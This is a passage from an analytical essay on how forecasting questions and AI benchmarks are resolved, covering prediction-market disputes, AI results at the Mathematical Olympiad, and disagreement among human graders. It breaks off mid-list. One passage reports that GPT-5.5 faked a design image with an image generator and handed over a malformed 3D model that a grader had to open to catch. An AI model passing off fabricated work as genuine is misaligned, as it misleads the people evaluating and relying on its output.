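Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, had vowed not to wear a suit until the war with Russia ended, and Polymarket traders bet on when he would wear one. In Alexander's account, Zelensky wore a smart jacket to the Pope's funeral in 2025. Most news organisations did not call it a suit, and UMA voters ruled "No". His later outfits looked more like suits, and the press began to call them that. The voters were supposed to respect both their earlier ruling and the media consensus, which now conflicted. They changed sides several times before settling on "No". Shepstone lists a volume of about $14 million for the July 2025 market, while Alexander puts the betting at over $100 million, perhaps because he counts several months' markets together.

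The word "suit" was vague, and more evidence would not have helped because everyone had seen the photographs. A menswear writer told Wired that the outfit was technically a suit but that most people wouldn't think of it as one. A rule that defined the garment, or named one person to judge it, would have ended the argument. In June 2026, much more money depended on the word "permanent". Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that traders disputed whether an interim agreement with Iran counted as permanent peace.

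Kalshi's contract on the size of the 2025 Oscars television audience was to resolve when a major news source published the figure. The New York Times published one within minutes of the ceremony, without calling it preliminary, and corrected it to a higher one the next day. Kalshi used the first figure and refused to change its verdict, so traders who had predicted the true audience lost. Shepstone lists this as a case where Kalshi paid the wrong side, whereas Alexander regards it as an honest ambiguity. Alexander's reading seems fairer, because the rule set the moment of resolution and did not mention revisions.

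The same problem can arise whenever an AI question relies on a leaderboard or dashboard, because the maintainers may rerun a model or correct a score after the deadline. Question writers can plan for this in the criteria. On Metaculus, for example, a question may resolve on initial reports and allow re-resolution if the final figures differ.

A third kind of dispute arises when an event happens before a deadline but the public learns of it late. Traders faced this problem in 2026 when the company Strategy was late to disclose a sale of bitcoin. A similar dispute followed the death of Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader. Polymarket had asked whether he would be out of power by 28 February 2026, as judged by "a consensus of credible reporting". Reports of his death appeared that day, and traders then argued over whether those reports had amounted to a consensus before the deadline, according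 to Breen's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*.

In AI, the gap between an event and its announcement can be much longer than a few hours. A company might pass a benchmark threshold on 20 December and publish the result in January. A question asking whether the threshold would be passed by the end of the year should then resolve "Yes", while one asking whether a passing score would be published by then should resolve "No". Many forecasters would not notice this difference in wording until it affected the resolution.

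### The letter of the rules and their intent

Most of these arguments are ultimately about whether a resolver should follow the words of the criteria or the purpose behind them. Metaculus favours the words, and compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two people read a question carefully and understand it differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own. The combined forecast is also worse, because it averages answers to two different questions. Keeping close to the text reduces both problems, because all forecasters share the same text and can't all know what the question's author had in mind.

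But a precise question can measure the wrong thing. Forecasters have discussed the example of whether a particular US gun bill, H.R. 2280, would pass. That question is easy to resolve, but if Congress moved the same provisions into another bill and passed that one, the answer would be "No", even though what people cared about had happened. A broader question, about any law that restricts buying guns on someone else's behalf, avoids this problem. It creates more borderline cases, but they are at least about gun control rather than bill numbers.

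Literal rules also depend on people reading them. Kalshi had a contract on whether Khamenei would be "out of office", with about $21.7 million traded. Many people expected his death to settle it as "Yes", but the published terms contained an exception for death, and Kalshi followed it by paying at the last price before he died. After an outcry, it reimbursed fees and net losses, and in March it added the exception to its general rulebook. Kalshi's verdict was right under the published terms, but many traders had evidently relied on the headline, so the price was a poor guide to what the contract actually covered. A contract on PredictIt, another market, covered any way of vacating the office and resolved "Yes".

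Detailed definitions still leave resolvers with discretion. In January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the US government announced that it would "run the country". Polymarket had defined an invasion as "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", and the question resolved "No". The definition required a judgment about American intentions instead of the meaning of "invasion", and intentions are hardly easier to establish.

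Even Metaculus sometimes relies on intent. Its example is a question about whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030. The detonations of 1945 might satisfy the literal wording, but everyone understands from common sense that the question is about the next one. Common sense did not settle another question, about whether Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news feed recommendations. The question's author didn't know that Facebook already had such a feature, and the administrators resolved the question as ambiguous instead of guessing what the author would have wanted.

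One compromise from the discussion of the gun bill is to use intent to choose between readings only when the wording is unclear. However, people disagree about which wordings are clear. One forecaster cited a question that its author thought completely unambiguous but another reader did not. The rule is still better than either extreme because it at least prevents a resolver from overriding plain words. It works best if somebody writes down the intent beforehand. For example, one line in the criteria about calculators and code would have prevented the dispute over MATH scores.

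### How often questions go wrong

Alexander thinks these disputes attract too much attention. By his count, Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand, so a few are bound to go wrong. Of the four rules disputes he describes, he considers only one a real breakdown, a vote on whether Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States. He regards the others, including those over the suit and the Oscars, as honest disputes over ambiguous rules, and argues that nobody can write rules in advance for every possible situation. He treats cheating, such as altering a war map that a market relied on, as a separate problem.

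The figures mostly support him. Shepstone reports that roughly 98.5% of Polymarket's markets settle without a vote, so about 1.5% go to one. This is hard to reconcile with the previous section's figure of less than 1% disputed, because a market must be disputed twice before it goes to a vote. The two figures probably cover different periods or count markets differently, but disputes are rare by either one.

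But a low average is weak evidence about AI questions. Alexander notes that sports make up 81% of Kalshi's monthly trading volume and 37% of Polymarket's, and a league's official result settles most sports bets. In 2024 one commentator guessed that fewer than 5% of Polymarket's markets were contentious, but that 33% of AI questions on Metaculus and 66% of those on Manifold were significantly ambiguous, meaning that the ambiguity would shift the commentator's own probability by more than ten percentage points. These percentages were impressions and were not based on a published count.

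The guess is compatible with a much lower rate of cancellation. A question might ask whether a model will score above 50% without specifying whether web search is allowed. If the best score is 30% without search and 35% with it, the answer is no either way. The ambiguity affects the verdict only when the threshold falls between the two scores, but it affects the forecasts from the start, because people with the same beliefs about AI may enter different probabilities if they interpret the question differently.

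Better data exist for annulment. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8% and compare it with the rate for questions written by language models. Their system searched the web, drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts, and had other models check each one for quality, ambiguity and whether an automated resolver could settle it. They kept only questions with top marks on all three checks and removed duplicates, which left 1,499. An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 of these by hand and annulled three. From this they estimate an annulment rate of 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%.

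Bosse and colleagues conclude that the machine-written questions match or exceed human-written ones in quality. "Match" is the safer claim, because the interval includes Metaculus's 8%. The comparison also favours the machine-written questions because they were all due to resolve within about three months, while many Metaculus questions run for years, leaving more time for a source to vanish or an assumption to fail. Experts who read 149 of the machine-written questions in advance rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, even after filtering. AI was not one of the twelve topics into which the researchers sorted the questions, so the study can't show whether the method would work for questions about benchmarks.

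### The AI Forecasting Resolution Council

The 2024 commentator thought it would be easy to halve the ambiguity in AI questions but hard to get it down to 5%, and suggested that Metaculus appoint a moderator who specialised in AI benchmarks. In 2019 the forecasting project Parallel Forecast had already announced a more ambitious version of this idea, the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteers with technical expertise in AI who would give verdicts for any platform that asked.

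The council was meant to make new kinds of question possible. Suppose someone had predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program could learn to play the board game Othello at a superhuman level purely by playing against itself. The methods behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, could very plausibly have done it, but if nobody had built the Othello program, a strict resolver would have to rule "No". The organisers proposed asking instead whether experts would be more than 95% confident that the technology of 2020 could do it, given certain resources. Forecasters could then concentrate on technical progress without having to predict who would take up which project.

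Experts could also compare results when researchers had switched benchmarks, and decide whether a system relied on knowledge programmers had built in. The organisers suggested forecasting a panel's future opinion, such as how plausible a research agenda would seem in three years.

Each of these uses substitutes a judgment that only the panel can make for an event that anyone can check. That may be reasonable when the checkable event is nearly irrelevant, as with Othello. But forecasters then have to predict the experts' standards as well as the technology, and a change in the panel's membership could look like a change in AI. The organisers were aware of part of this problem and wanted evaluators whose opinions would be harder to predict than the underlying facts, so that forecasters would spend their effort on the facts.

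It is unclear what became of the council. It began as a trial with a few members and plans to add more, but none of the four platforms' procedures mentions it. The closest surviving equivalents are the Resolution Councils that Metaculus appoints for individual questions, which need not include AI specialists. Someone was still asking for a specialist moderator in 2024, which suggests that the council had not met the need.

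### Language models as resolvers

Language models could resolve far more questions than any panel of volunteers. Bosse and colleagues had them resolve all 1,499 of their questions in January 2026. Three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro researched each question on the web, and a unanimous verdict was final. If they disagreed, a fourth agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker.

The three agents disagreed on 131 questions, or 8.7%. Two of them had identical instructions but still disagreed with each other on 70. The expert forecaster checked the random sample of 100 and found four errors in the system's final verdicts: one wrong "Yes", one wrong "No", and two questions that it should have annulled. The estimated error rate is 4.9%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. This is in line with the hand check of CruxBench's automated resolver.

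The system was especially bad at recognising when a question had no fair answer. It annulled only five of the 1,499, when the expert's rate of three in a hundred would imply about 45. All five annulments came from the tiebreaker. The Gemini agents tended to accept the summaries in search results without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. The vote offered little protection against this, because the tiebreaker saw only the questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed, so nobody reviewed a mistake that all three made.

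The agents also struggled to establish that something had not happened. If the United States attacked Greenland, the attack would be widely reported, so a lack of news is good evidence that it didn't happen. A lack of news is much weaker evidence about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. A resolver has to search the Treasury's database to answer that question, and most agents had difficulty with forms and search boxes. The Gemini agents got this question wrong.

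Another question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list certain road-safety grants on its website between 15 October and 31 December 2025. Gemini 3 Pro looked at the current page, saw a "last updated" date within that period, and resolved the question. Depending on its instructions, Opus 4.5 either found archived copies of the page from the right dates or concluded that it could not verify the answer. Resolving a question about a benchmark leaderboard on a past date requires the same care, and newer models may well do this more reliably.

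Human resolution is slow even with AI assistance. The expert needed 13 minutes per question on average, and up to 55 for the hardest. At that rate, the full set would take about 325 hours. The sample of 100 questions took about 22 hours, but it contained so few errors that the true error rate could be anywhere from under 2% to nearly 10%.

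## One result, several verdicts: AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students write proofs for six problems, each worth up to seven points. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42, with full marks on the first five problems and nothing on the sixth. The threshold for a gold medal that year was 35, so losing one point on any of the five proofs would have meant silver.

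Forecasters had been betting for years on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their markets resolved very differently, largely because people use "an AI won gold" to mean that its proofs were right, that olympiad officials had graded them, or that the result met the terms of a particular contract.

### Who graded the proofs

OpenAI chose its own graders. Three former IMO medalists marked each proof independently, and the company finalised a score once all three agreed, according to the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). DeepMind's proofs went to IMO coordinators, who mark the students' papers. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison) quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that the coordinators had "officially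 graded and certified" the result. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the organisers had offered his company only a formal version of the contest, in which models write proofs in the computer language Lean. OpenAI declined because its model worked in ordinary language.

Coordination is more elaborate than either announcement suggests. *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025), a blog post by a coordinator at both olympiads, explains that before the exam the organisers write a confidential marking scheme for each problem, which sets out how many points typical partial progress earns. Each country's team leader then reads the students' solutions and argues their case to the coordinators, who consult one another so that every contestant loses the same number of points for the same gap.

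In *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Joseph Myers, who attended the 2025 olympiad, describes how team leaders and coordinators bargain over points. He says leaders are good at asking for points for anything that vaguely resembles an item in the marking scheme, and coordinators are good at refusing, though they sometimes award points that a leader has missed. Before the contest, Myers argued that AI proofs should go to coordinators who had just marked human work on the same problems. He later wrote that he didn't think any of the 91 coordinators had assessed OpenAI's proofs.

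Some of the other checks in 2025 were much more casual. In the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer grader recalls that employees of an AI company brought laptops to a dinner after the closing ceremony and asked graders to mark their model's solutions on the spot. The volunteer calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a couple of individual graders is very different from submitting work through channels endorsed by the olympiad's officials. Graders marking solutions at a dinner also have no team leader to argue with about the marks and no similar scripts to compare.

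The post doesn't name the company, and there is stronger evidence than this that DeepMind's grading was official. Dawn (2025) reported that Google quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as confirming the 35 points and saying that IMO graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) also includes an account of meetings on 16 July between IMO officials and the companies that had agreed to cooperate. It therefore seems fair to call DeepMind's grading official in the sense that the IMO's president confirmed the score. It is less clear whether the grading followed every step of the students' coordination, since nobody had published a protocol for AI entries in advance.

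### Whether the proofs were right

Both companies published their proofs, so outsiders could check them. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) concludes that both models solved the five problems "without a single logical gap", on a single submission each. A forum commenter who read the answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 expected both companies to get full marks on all three.

OpenAI's proofs were harder to mark because the model wrote in clipped fragments, interspersed with reassurances to itself. One reader quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* found a DeepMind proof good and OpenAI's proof of the same problem impenetrable. A participant in the Lean discussion worried that OpenAI's score would depend on how charitable the grader was, which was reasonable given that one point separated gold from silver. However, Epoch AI worked through a passage in this style and found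 the logic perfectly human-like. OpenAI's hand-picked graders probably reached the right score, even if they didn't have to defend it in the usual way.

A proof checker removes most of this discretion. The startup Harmonic posted Lean proofs of the same five problems, and a program can verify those proofs line by line. But someone still has to translate each problem into Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, pointed out in the Lean discussion that a company could try several translations until it found one its model could handle.

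A correct proof doesn't show how a model found it. On closing day, the IMO said it "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power was used, any human involvement and whether anyone could reproduce the results. It vouched only for the principle that a correct proof is valid whoever writes it. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* accordingly describes both companies' gold medals as unofficial, although coordinators had marked DeepMind's work.

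The mathematician Terence Tao, an IMO gold medalist, explained why the missing information matters by imagining a team leader who could give students several days per problem, let them work together, hand in only the best of their six answers, or quietly withdraw if none was any good. The students would still have written every proof, but a team that might otherwise miss bronze could reliably reach gold. Tao declined to comment on any company's self-reported result unless it had disclosed its methods beforehand. The option to withdraw quietly also affects the public record, because companies whose models did badly did not have to tell anyone.

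The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence has since written rules that deal with part of this problem. For its 2026 AI track, it required organisations to register in advance, gave them the tasks when the human rounds began, and set a six-hour submission window on each of two days (IOAI, 2026).

### What a gold medal measures

The IMO's medal thresholds depend on the students' scores. According to the regulations quoted in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026), gold, silver and bronze medals must be in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, and together they normally go to no more than half the contestants. The gold threshold was 29 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 again in 2026, so a score of 30 would have won gold in 2024 and 2026 but not in 2025. DeepMind scored 28 points in 2024, one short of the gold threshold.

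Epoch AI argues that the rise from 28 to 35 is weak evidence that models could solve harder problems. On a difficulty scale devised by the US team's coach, the five problems solved in 2025 were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. DeepMind's specialised system had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 paper had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so the newer models had no chance to match that result. Epoch AI does credit them with greater reliability. Even if a resolver correctly judges that a model reached gold, a reader could still draw the wrong conclusion about the trend.

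### The Christiano–Yudkowsky forecast

In a 2021 exchange, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI alignment researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, predicted how AI would do at the IMO. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the 2022–2025 olympiads would win gold at it, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or higher.

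Manifold's question on the forecast, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, was to resolve "Yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so Yudkowsky could in principle settle it by announcing that he had won. The question's author said he would wait for the two to confer first, but would accept a "Yes" from either.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had also described different events. Yudkowsky had noticed that the IMO Grand Challenge, the proposal they based the bet on, required developers to release their AI openly before the contest. He thought this was a foolish obstacle and restated his prediction to be about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano's prediction was still about an AI built before the olympiad. Traders then argued over whether a new model could count by solving the 2024 problems after that year's contest, until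 Christiano said he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

Before the 2025 results, Christiano wrote out how he would decide:

- The AI had to respect the contest's time limits and submit one proof per problem, and it got no partial credit.
- Its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best.
- If they made the attempt less than a week after the olympiad, he would give them the benefit of the doubt on this unless they had clearly adjusted the system after a failed attempt.
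- He expected a company to do its own grading, and would accept its conclusion if it looked defensible.
- If the grading was seriously uncertain, he would estimate the chance that the proofs would earn gold with an effective team leader arguing for them.

These criteria are unusually detailed, and they replace official certification with one informed person's judgment. Under them, the choice of graders did not disqualify OpenAI, as long as its published proofs were correct. In a July 2025 copy of the page that included these criteria, traders had put the chance of "Yes" at 45%, and the price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement.

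The verdict on the same proofs also determines which forecaster scores better. If the verdict is "Yes", Yudkowsky's 16% gets a Brier score of about 0.71 and Christiano's 8% gets a worse one of 0.85. If a resolver had insisted on the open-release rule and ruled "No", Christiano would have scored better, with 0.006 against Yudkowsky's 0.026.

Manifold had also offered a sweepstakes version of the question, in which traders could exchange winnings for cash. It closed that version early because the criteria were "not really good enough", according to a reply to a trader. It apparently resolved "N/A" in December 2024, months before the olympiad.

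### Contracts that named a prize

Polymarket and Kalshi relied on the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize instead of the two forecasters. The AIMO Prize is a $10 million competition meant to encourage open-source models. Kalshi named the prize's sponsor, the trading firm XTX Markets.

| Question | What settles it | How a closed model's 35 points fares |
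|---|---|---|
| Manifold, on the two forecasts | Acknowledgement by Christiano or Yudkowsky | Counts if either man accepts it |
| Manifold, with its own rules | Reliable publications within a month of the contest | Appears to count |
| Kalshi | The IMO Grand Challenge Committee and XTX Markets | Needs recognition from bodies that favour open models |
| Polymarket | The IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize | Fails unless one of them declares a winner |

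The second question in the table, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, required a gold-medal score under the students' time limits and without internet access. It did not limit computing power or require an open model. Both companies reported results that met those terms.

Polymarket's wording was less straightforward. Its first condition for a "Yes" was that "any AI gets a gold medal", which a trader could easily read as covering DeepMind's confirmed score. But the rules then named the market's two sources, and the market would resolve "Yes" if either showed that an AI had won the challenge or prize. OpenAI and DeepMind had both used closed, unreleased models, so they hadn't met the Grand Challenge's condition and were not what the AIMO Prize was meant to reward. A literal reader could also argue that no AI receives a medal, since contestants must be under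 20.

About $1 million changed hands on Polymarket's contract, and the last "Yes" shares sold for around 0.1 cents each. Traders were almost certain that the two announcements would not make the contract resolve "Yes", which they could believe even if they accepted the proofs as correct.

The open-source condition was easy to miss. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* specified the current olympiad and allowed training on earlier problems, but its summary did not mention that the model had to be open. Readers had to look up the named sources to find that out. On Manifold's second question, one trader noticed that real-money markets were at 30% while Manifold was at 70%, and another guessed that the real-money markets were about open-source AI.

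If both groups of traders agreed on how likely an AI was to reach a gold-level score, those prices implied that such a score would satisfy the real-money contracts only about 43% of the time (0.30 / 0.70). The gap may have had other causes, including the use of play money in one market and dollars in the other. Still, averaging the two prices to get "the market's forecast" of AI gold would have produced a number that didn't estimate the probability of either event.

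Naming an outside source can also give power to people who never agreed to be resolvers. Before the contest, Buzzard wrote that he was nervous, partly because people might have "lots of money riding on my opinion" about whether an AI had met the Grand Challenge.

### Perfect scores and a renewed contract in 2026

AI systems scored higher at the next olympiad, in Shanghai in July 2026, and the procedure for official grading was clearer. Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote, both reported perfect scores of 42, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. According to Xiaohongshu's account in GMA's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, the companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam, had to answer within a time limit without human help, and sent their solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading.

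This account of the grading comes from the company that benefits from it, but another entrant's report makes it more believable. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models that officially entered the same contest. Official graders marked all of its proofs and gave it 30 points, one above the gold threshold.

The Nemotron system's internal model grader and a separate panel of models both estimated its score at about 32 points, but the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave each proof one point. The other four problems are worth 28 points altogether, so the system must have earned full marks on all of them. The two points of partial credit won it the gold. Under Christiano's rule of no partial credit, the same six answers would have missed gold.

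Other developers arranged their own marking. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gave each proof either seven points or zero, had a different model audit it, and asked three past medalists to review the audits. By that standard, Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems. *Magenta* (2026) had the coding agent Codex grade against reference answers that included solutions by another model, Kimi K3, and had a former medalist mark the work separately. The investor Deedy Das reported on LinkedIn that four models had scored 42 in his own test. These results leave little doubt that AI could solve the whole paper by mid-2026, but a total from an all-or-nothing audit isn't quite comparable with one from IMO coordinators.

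The perfect scores did not settle the betting. Polymarket had opened a new contract in November 2025 with the same two sources, and in August 2026 *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* still showed only a 15% chance of "Yes". The commentary beside the price attributed this to doubts about whether an AI graded separately from the students had really entered the contest. A more basic difficulty was that even an official 42 does not require either organisation to declare a winner. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that Xiaohongshu planned to release its model openly "in the near future", which would be too late to satisfy the Grand Challenge's rule.

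Only about $10,000 had been traded on the new contract, so its price is weak evidence. But by August there was little doubt about whether an AI could reach gold that year, so anyone who bought "Yes" at 15 cents was betting mainly on what the two named organisations would announce before 31 December, and on how Polymarket's resolvers would interpret the rules if the organisations announced nothing.

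## Human experts as graders and as authors of answer keys and tests

Olympiad coordinators work from a marking scheme and see hundreds of attempts at the same problem. An expert who grades an AI's floor plan or medical advice has less guidance, so the grade depends more on the expert's own standards. Experts also write the answer keys and software tests that programs later use for grading.

### Grading professional work

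In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, models produce the reports, spreadsheets and slides that people in 44 occupations make at work, and professionals compare the results with a human expert's version. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers 240 freelance projects, such as animations and architectural plans, and evaluators decide whether a client would accept an agent's work.

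OpenAI's HealthBench scores replies to health questions against rubrics that physicians wrote. A model grader produces the published scores, but physicians also graded a large sample of replies as a check. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the physicians' verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*.

| | GDPval | HealthBench | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | Three professionals from the occupation for each output | Usually two physicians for each reply and criterion | Three trained evaluators for each project |
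| Blinding | No labels, but style could reveal the source | Unclear | None: graders knew which version was the human's |
| Agreement | 70.8%, with partial credit for near-agreement | Unanimous in 77.5% of cases | 94.4% |
| Published score | Share of comparisons the model won or tied | Points earned as a share of the points available | Share of projects that most graders passed |

The three agreement figures are not comparable because each uses a different formula and chance alone would produce a different level of agreement in each benchmark.

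GDPval's graders saw a request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The researchers collected three outputs per model for each of 220 tasks, and three people graded each output. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

The blinding was imperfect because the researchers removed model names from the filenames but didn't change the style of the outputs. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader who recognized the source could have let strong feelings about AI, or about one company, affect the grade.

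To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value $H$ of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is the average of

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

A win paired with a tie therefore counts as half an agreement. Graders who chose among the three verdicts at random, with equal probability, would score 55.6% on this measure, so 70.8% is only 15.2 points above chance. The researchers considered Cohen's kappa less suitable because the verdicts are ordered, but weighted kappa is designed for ordered categories. If the verdicts were equally frequent, weighted kappa would be (0.708 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556), or about 0.34.

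Other experts later re-examined a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. They most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's, though in about 23% of ratings they judged it better. These reversals do not justify raising GPT-5's score, because the experts re-examined only losses, and re-examining wins might have reversed just as many.

In the Remote Labor Index, graders compared an AI agent's work with a reference that they knew a human professional had made. The researchers had tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. They therefore asked graders for one overall verdict, from the viewpoint of a reasonable client. Graders were told to forgive an agent's minor flaws if the human's version had similar ones. Comparisons took an average of 11.4 minutes, although the projects had taken professionals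 an average of 28.9 hours.

Such short reviews were often enough because many deliverables had obvious faults. Nearly 18% had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. Better work takes longer to judge. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a bathroom redesign for which GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture and a 3D model. GPT-5.5 had faked the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was malformed. A grader had to open the 3D file to discover this.

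The 94.4% agreement is little evidence of how well graders recognised success, because nearly every project failed. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.41 if each grader passed 5% of projects, but only 0.04 if each passed 3%. The researchers expected raw agreement to fall as the agents improved. When graders compared two agents' work with each other instead of with the human's, and could choose either one or a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time.

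The best agent in the original test passed 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. The researchers audited every pass, because even a few false passes would have distorted such a low score. To check for false fails, they reviewed a random sample of 50 comparisons and found none, so the false-fail rate was at most 5.8%, with 95% confidence. At a rate of 5.8%, the graders would have wrongly failed about 14 of an agent's 240 projects, more than twice as many as the best agent passed. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, gives no confidence intervals for these scores. Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%, which a few false fails would distort much less.

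HealthBench divides the judgment into separate criteria. Physicians decided whether a reply met a single criterion, such as asking for missing information. In a full evaluation, the model grader checks each criterion separately. Each criterion the reply meets adds points for desirable content or subtracts them for undesirable content, and the total is divided by the maximum available. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which applied HealthBench's rubrics to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, used a median of 12 criteria per answer.

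Physicians still disagreed when they graded replies on one criterion at a time. Borgohain and Mariathas report 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 pairs of a reply and a criterion, and the physicians split on 22.5% of the pairs. Because they judged 77% of criteria met, they would often agree by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, is only about 0.37.

Two physicians who graded a Japanese version, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), agreed at a similar raw rate, 75.6%, but had a higher kappa, 0.51, because their verdicts were more evenly split between "met" and "not met". Their differences did not cancel out when many criteria were added up, and across 78 cases their scores for the same reply differed by an average of 0.235, where 1 is full marks.

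### When more than one verdict is defensible

In some of these disagreements, either verdict is defensible, which researchers call rating indeterminacy. Most grading forms still require a single choice, so they don't record when a grader could have chosen either verdict.

Suppose ten physicians judge whether a reply about a patient's chest pain was urgent enough, and they split five to five. The recorded verdicts don't show why they split. Five may be sure it was urgent enough and five sure it wasn't, which is a real medical disagreement. Or all ten may agree that either verdict is reasonable, and each picked one because the form required it.

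The difference matters when the instructions change. If graders are told to fail a reply when in doubt, the first panel still splits five to five, but the second now fails the reply unanimously. If a fifth of a benchmark's replies were like the second panel's case, the instruction could change a model's score by up to 20 points, even if the replies and the physicians' beliefs about them stayed the same.

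An alternative is to let graders mark every verdict they could defend. A model with 60 replies that clearly pass, 20 that clearly fail and 20 that could go either way would then score between 60% and 80%. If graders had to choose one verdict per reply, that model might score 70%, and so might a model whose replies nearly all had clear verdicts. Readers couldn't tell from the two scores that the second depends much less on judgment calls.

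Majority votes hide disagreement among graders. In the Remote Labor Index, a two-to-one vote counts the same as a unanimous one. In comparisons between two agents, if one grader prefers the first agent, another prefers the second and the third sees no difference, the recorded result is indifference, just as it would be if all three had found the two pieces of work equally good.

The HealthBench verdicts were also forced choices, so nobody can count the indeterminate cases directly. But Borgohain and Mariathas rule out a few harsh or lenient physicians as the main source of disagreement. Differences in strictness account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers reduced the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion the physicians were applying accounts for another 15.8% of the variation.

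They describe the remaining 81.8% as specific to the case and conclude that the limit on agreement is largely structural. But that percentage includes real differences in quality as well as disagreement, since some replies plainly meet a criterion and others plainly don't.

They also found that when a question lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing, the odds of physicians disagreeing were about two and a half times as high as when there was no uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain, the odds hardly changed, perhaps because physicians can agree that a reply should admit uncertainty even when none of them knows the right treatment. Benchmark designers could probably reduce disagreement somewhat by supplying the missing context, but missing context and ambiguous phrasing together explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

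### Tests that are too strict or too lax

Whoever writes a test suite has to imagine the different ways a programmer might solve the problem or get it wrong, and can easily miss some.

Suppose a task is to make a program reject invalid dates. A hidden test that requires the exact error message "Bad date" is too strict unless the instructions specified that wording, because it will fail a program that correctly rejects the date but displays "Invalid date". If the only test enters 31 February, it is too lax, because a program that rejects that date but accepts 31 April will pass.

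Written rubrics have the same problems. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric for adding a column of totals to a spreadsheet and leaving the other sheets unchanged. The rubric looks complete until someone reads it beside several solutions. No criterion distinguishes a solution that uses formulas from one that pastes in the numbers, which will be wrong as soon as anyone edits the data. The rubric also doesn't specify whether changing the style of a header on another sheet counts as a modification. Hasanbeig and colleagues conclude that rubric authors can't find these faults by inspection alone and have to try the rubric on varied attempts.

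OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and found that it had fundamental design problems and that models had seen some of its material in training. It then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, another widely used benchmark, which is harder and built in a similar way from the history of real software projects. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited that benchmark too.

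OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of a coding benchmark for broken tasks. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks after examining the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task in its original software environment, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming an opinion before they saw the automated analysis. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%.

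OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds:

- tests that demand details the instructions never mentioned;
- instructions that omit a requirement which the hidden tests enforce;
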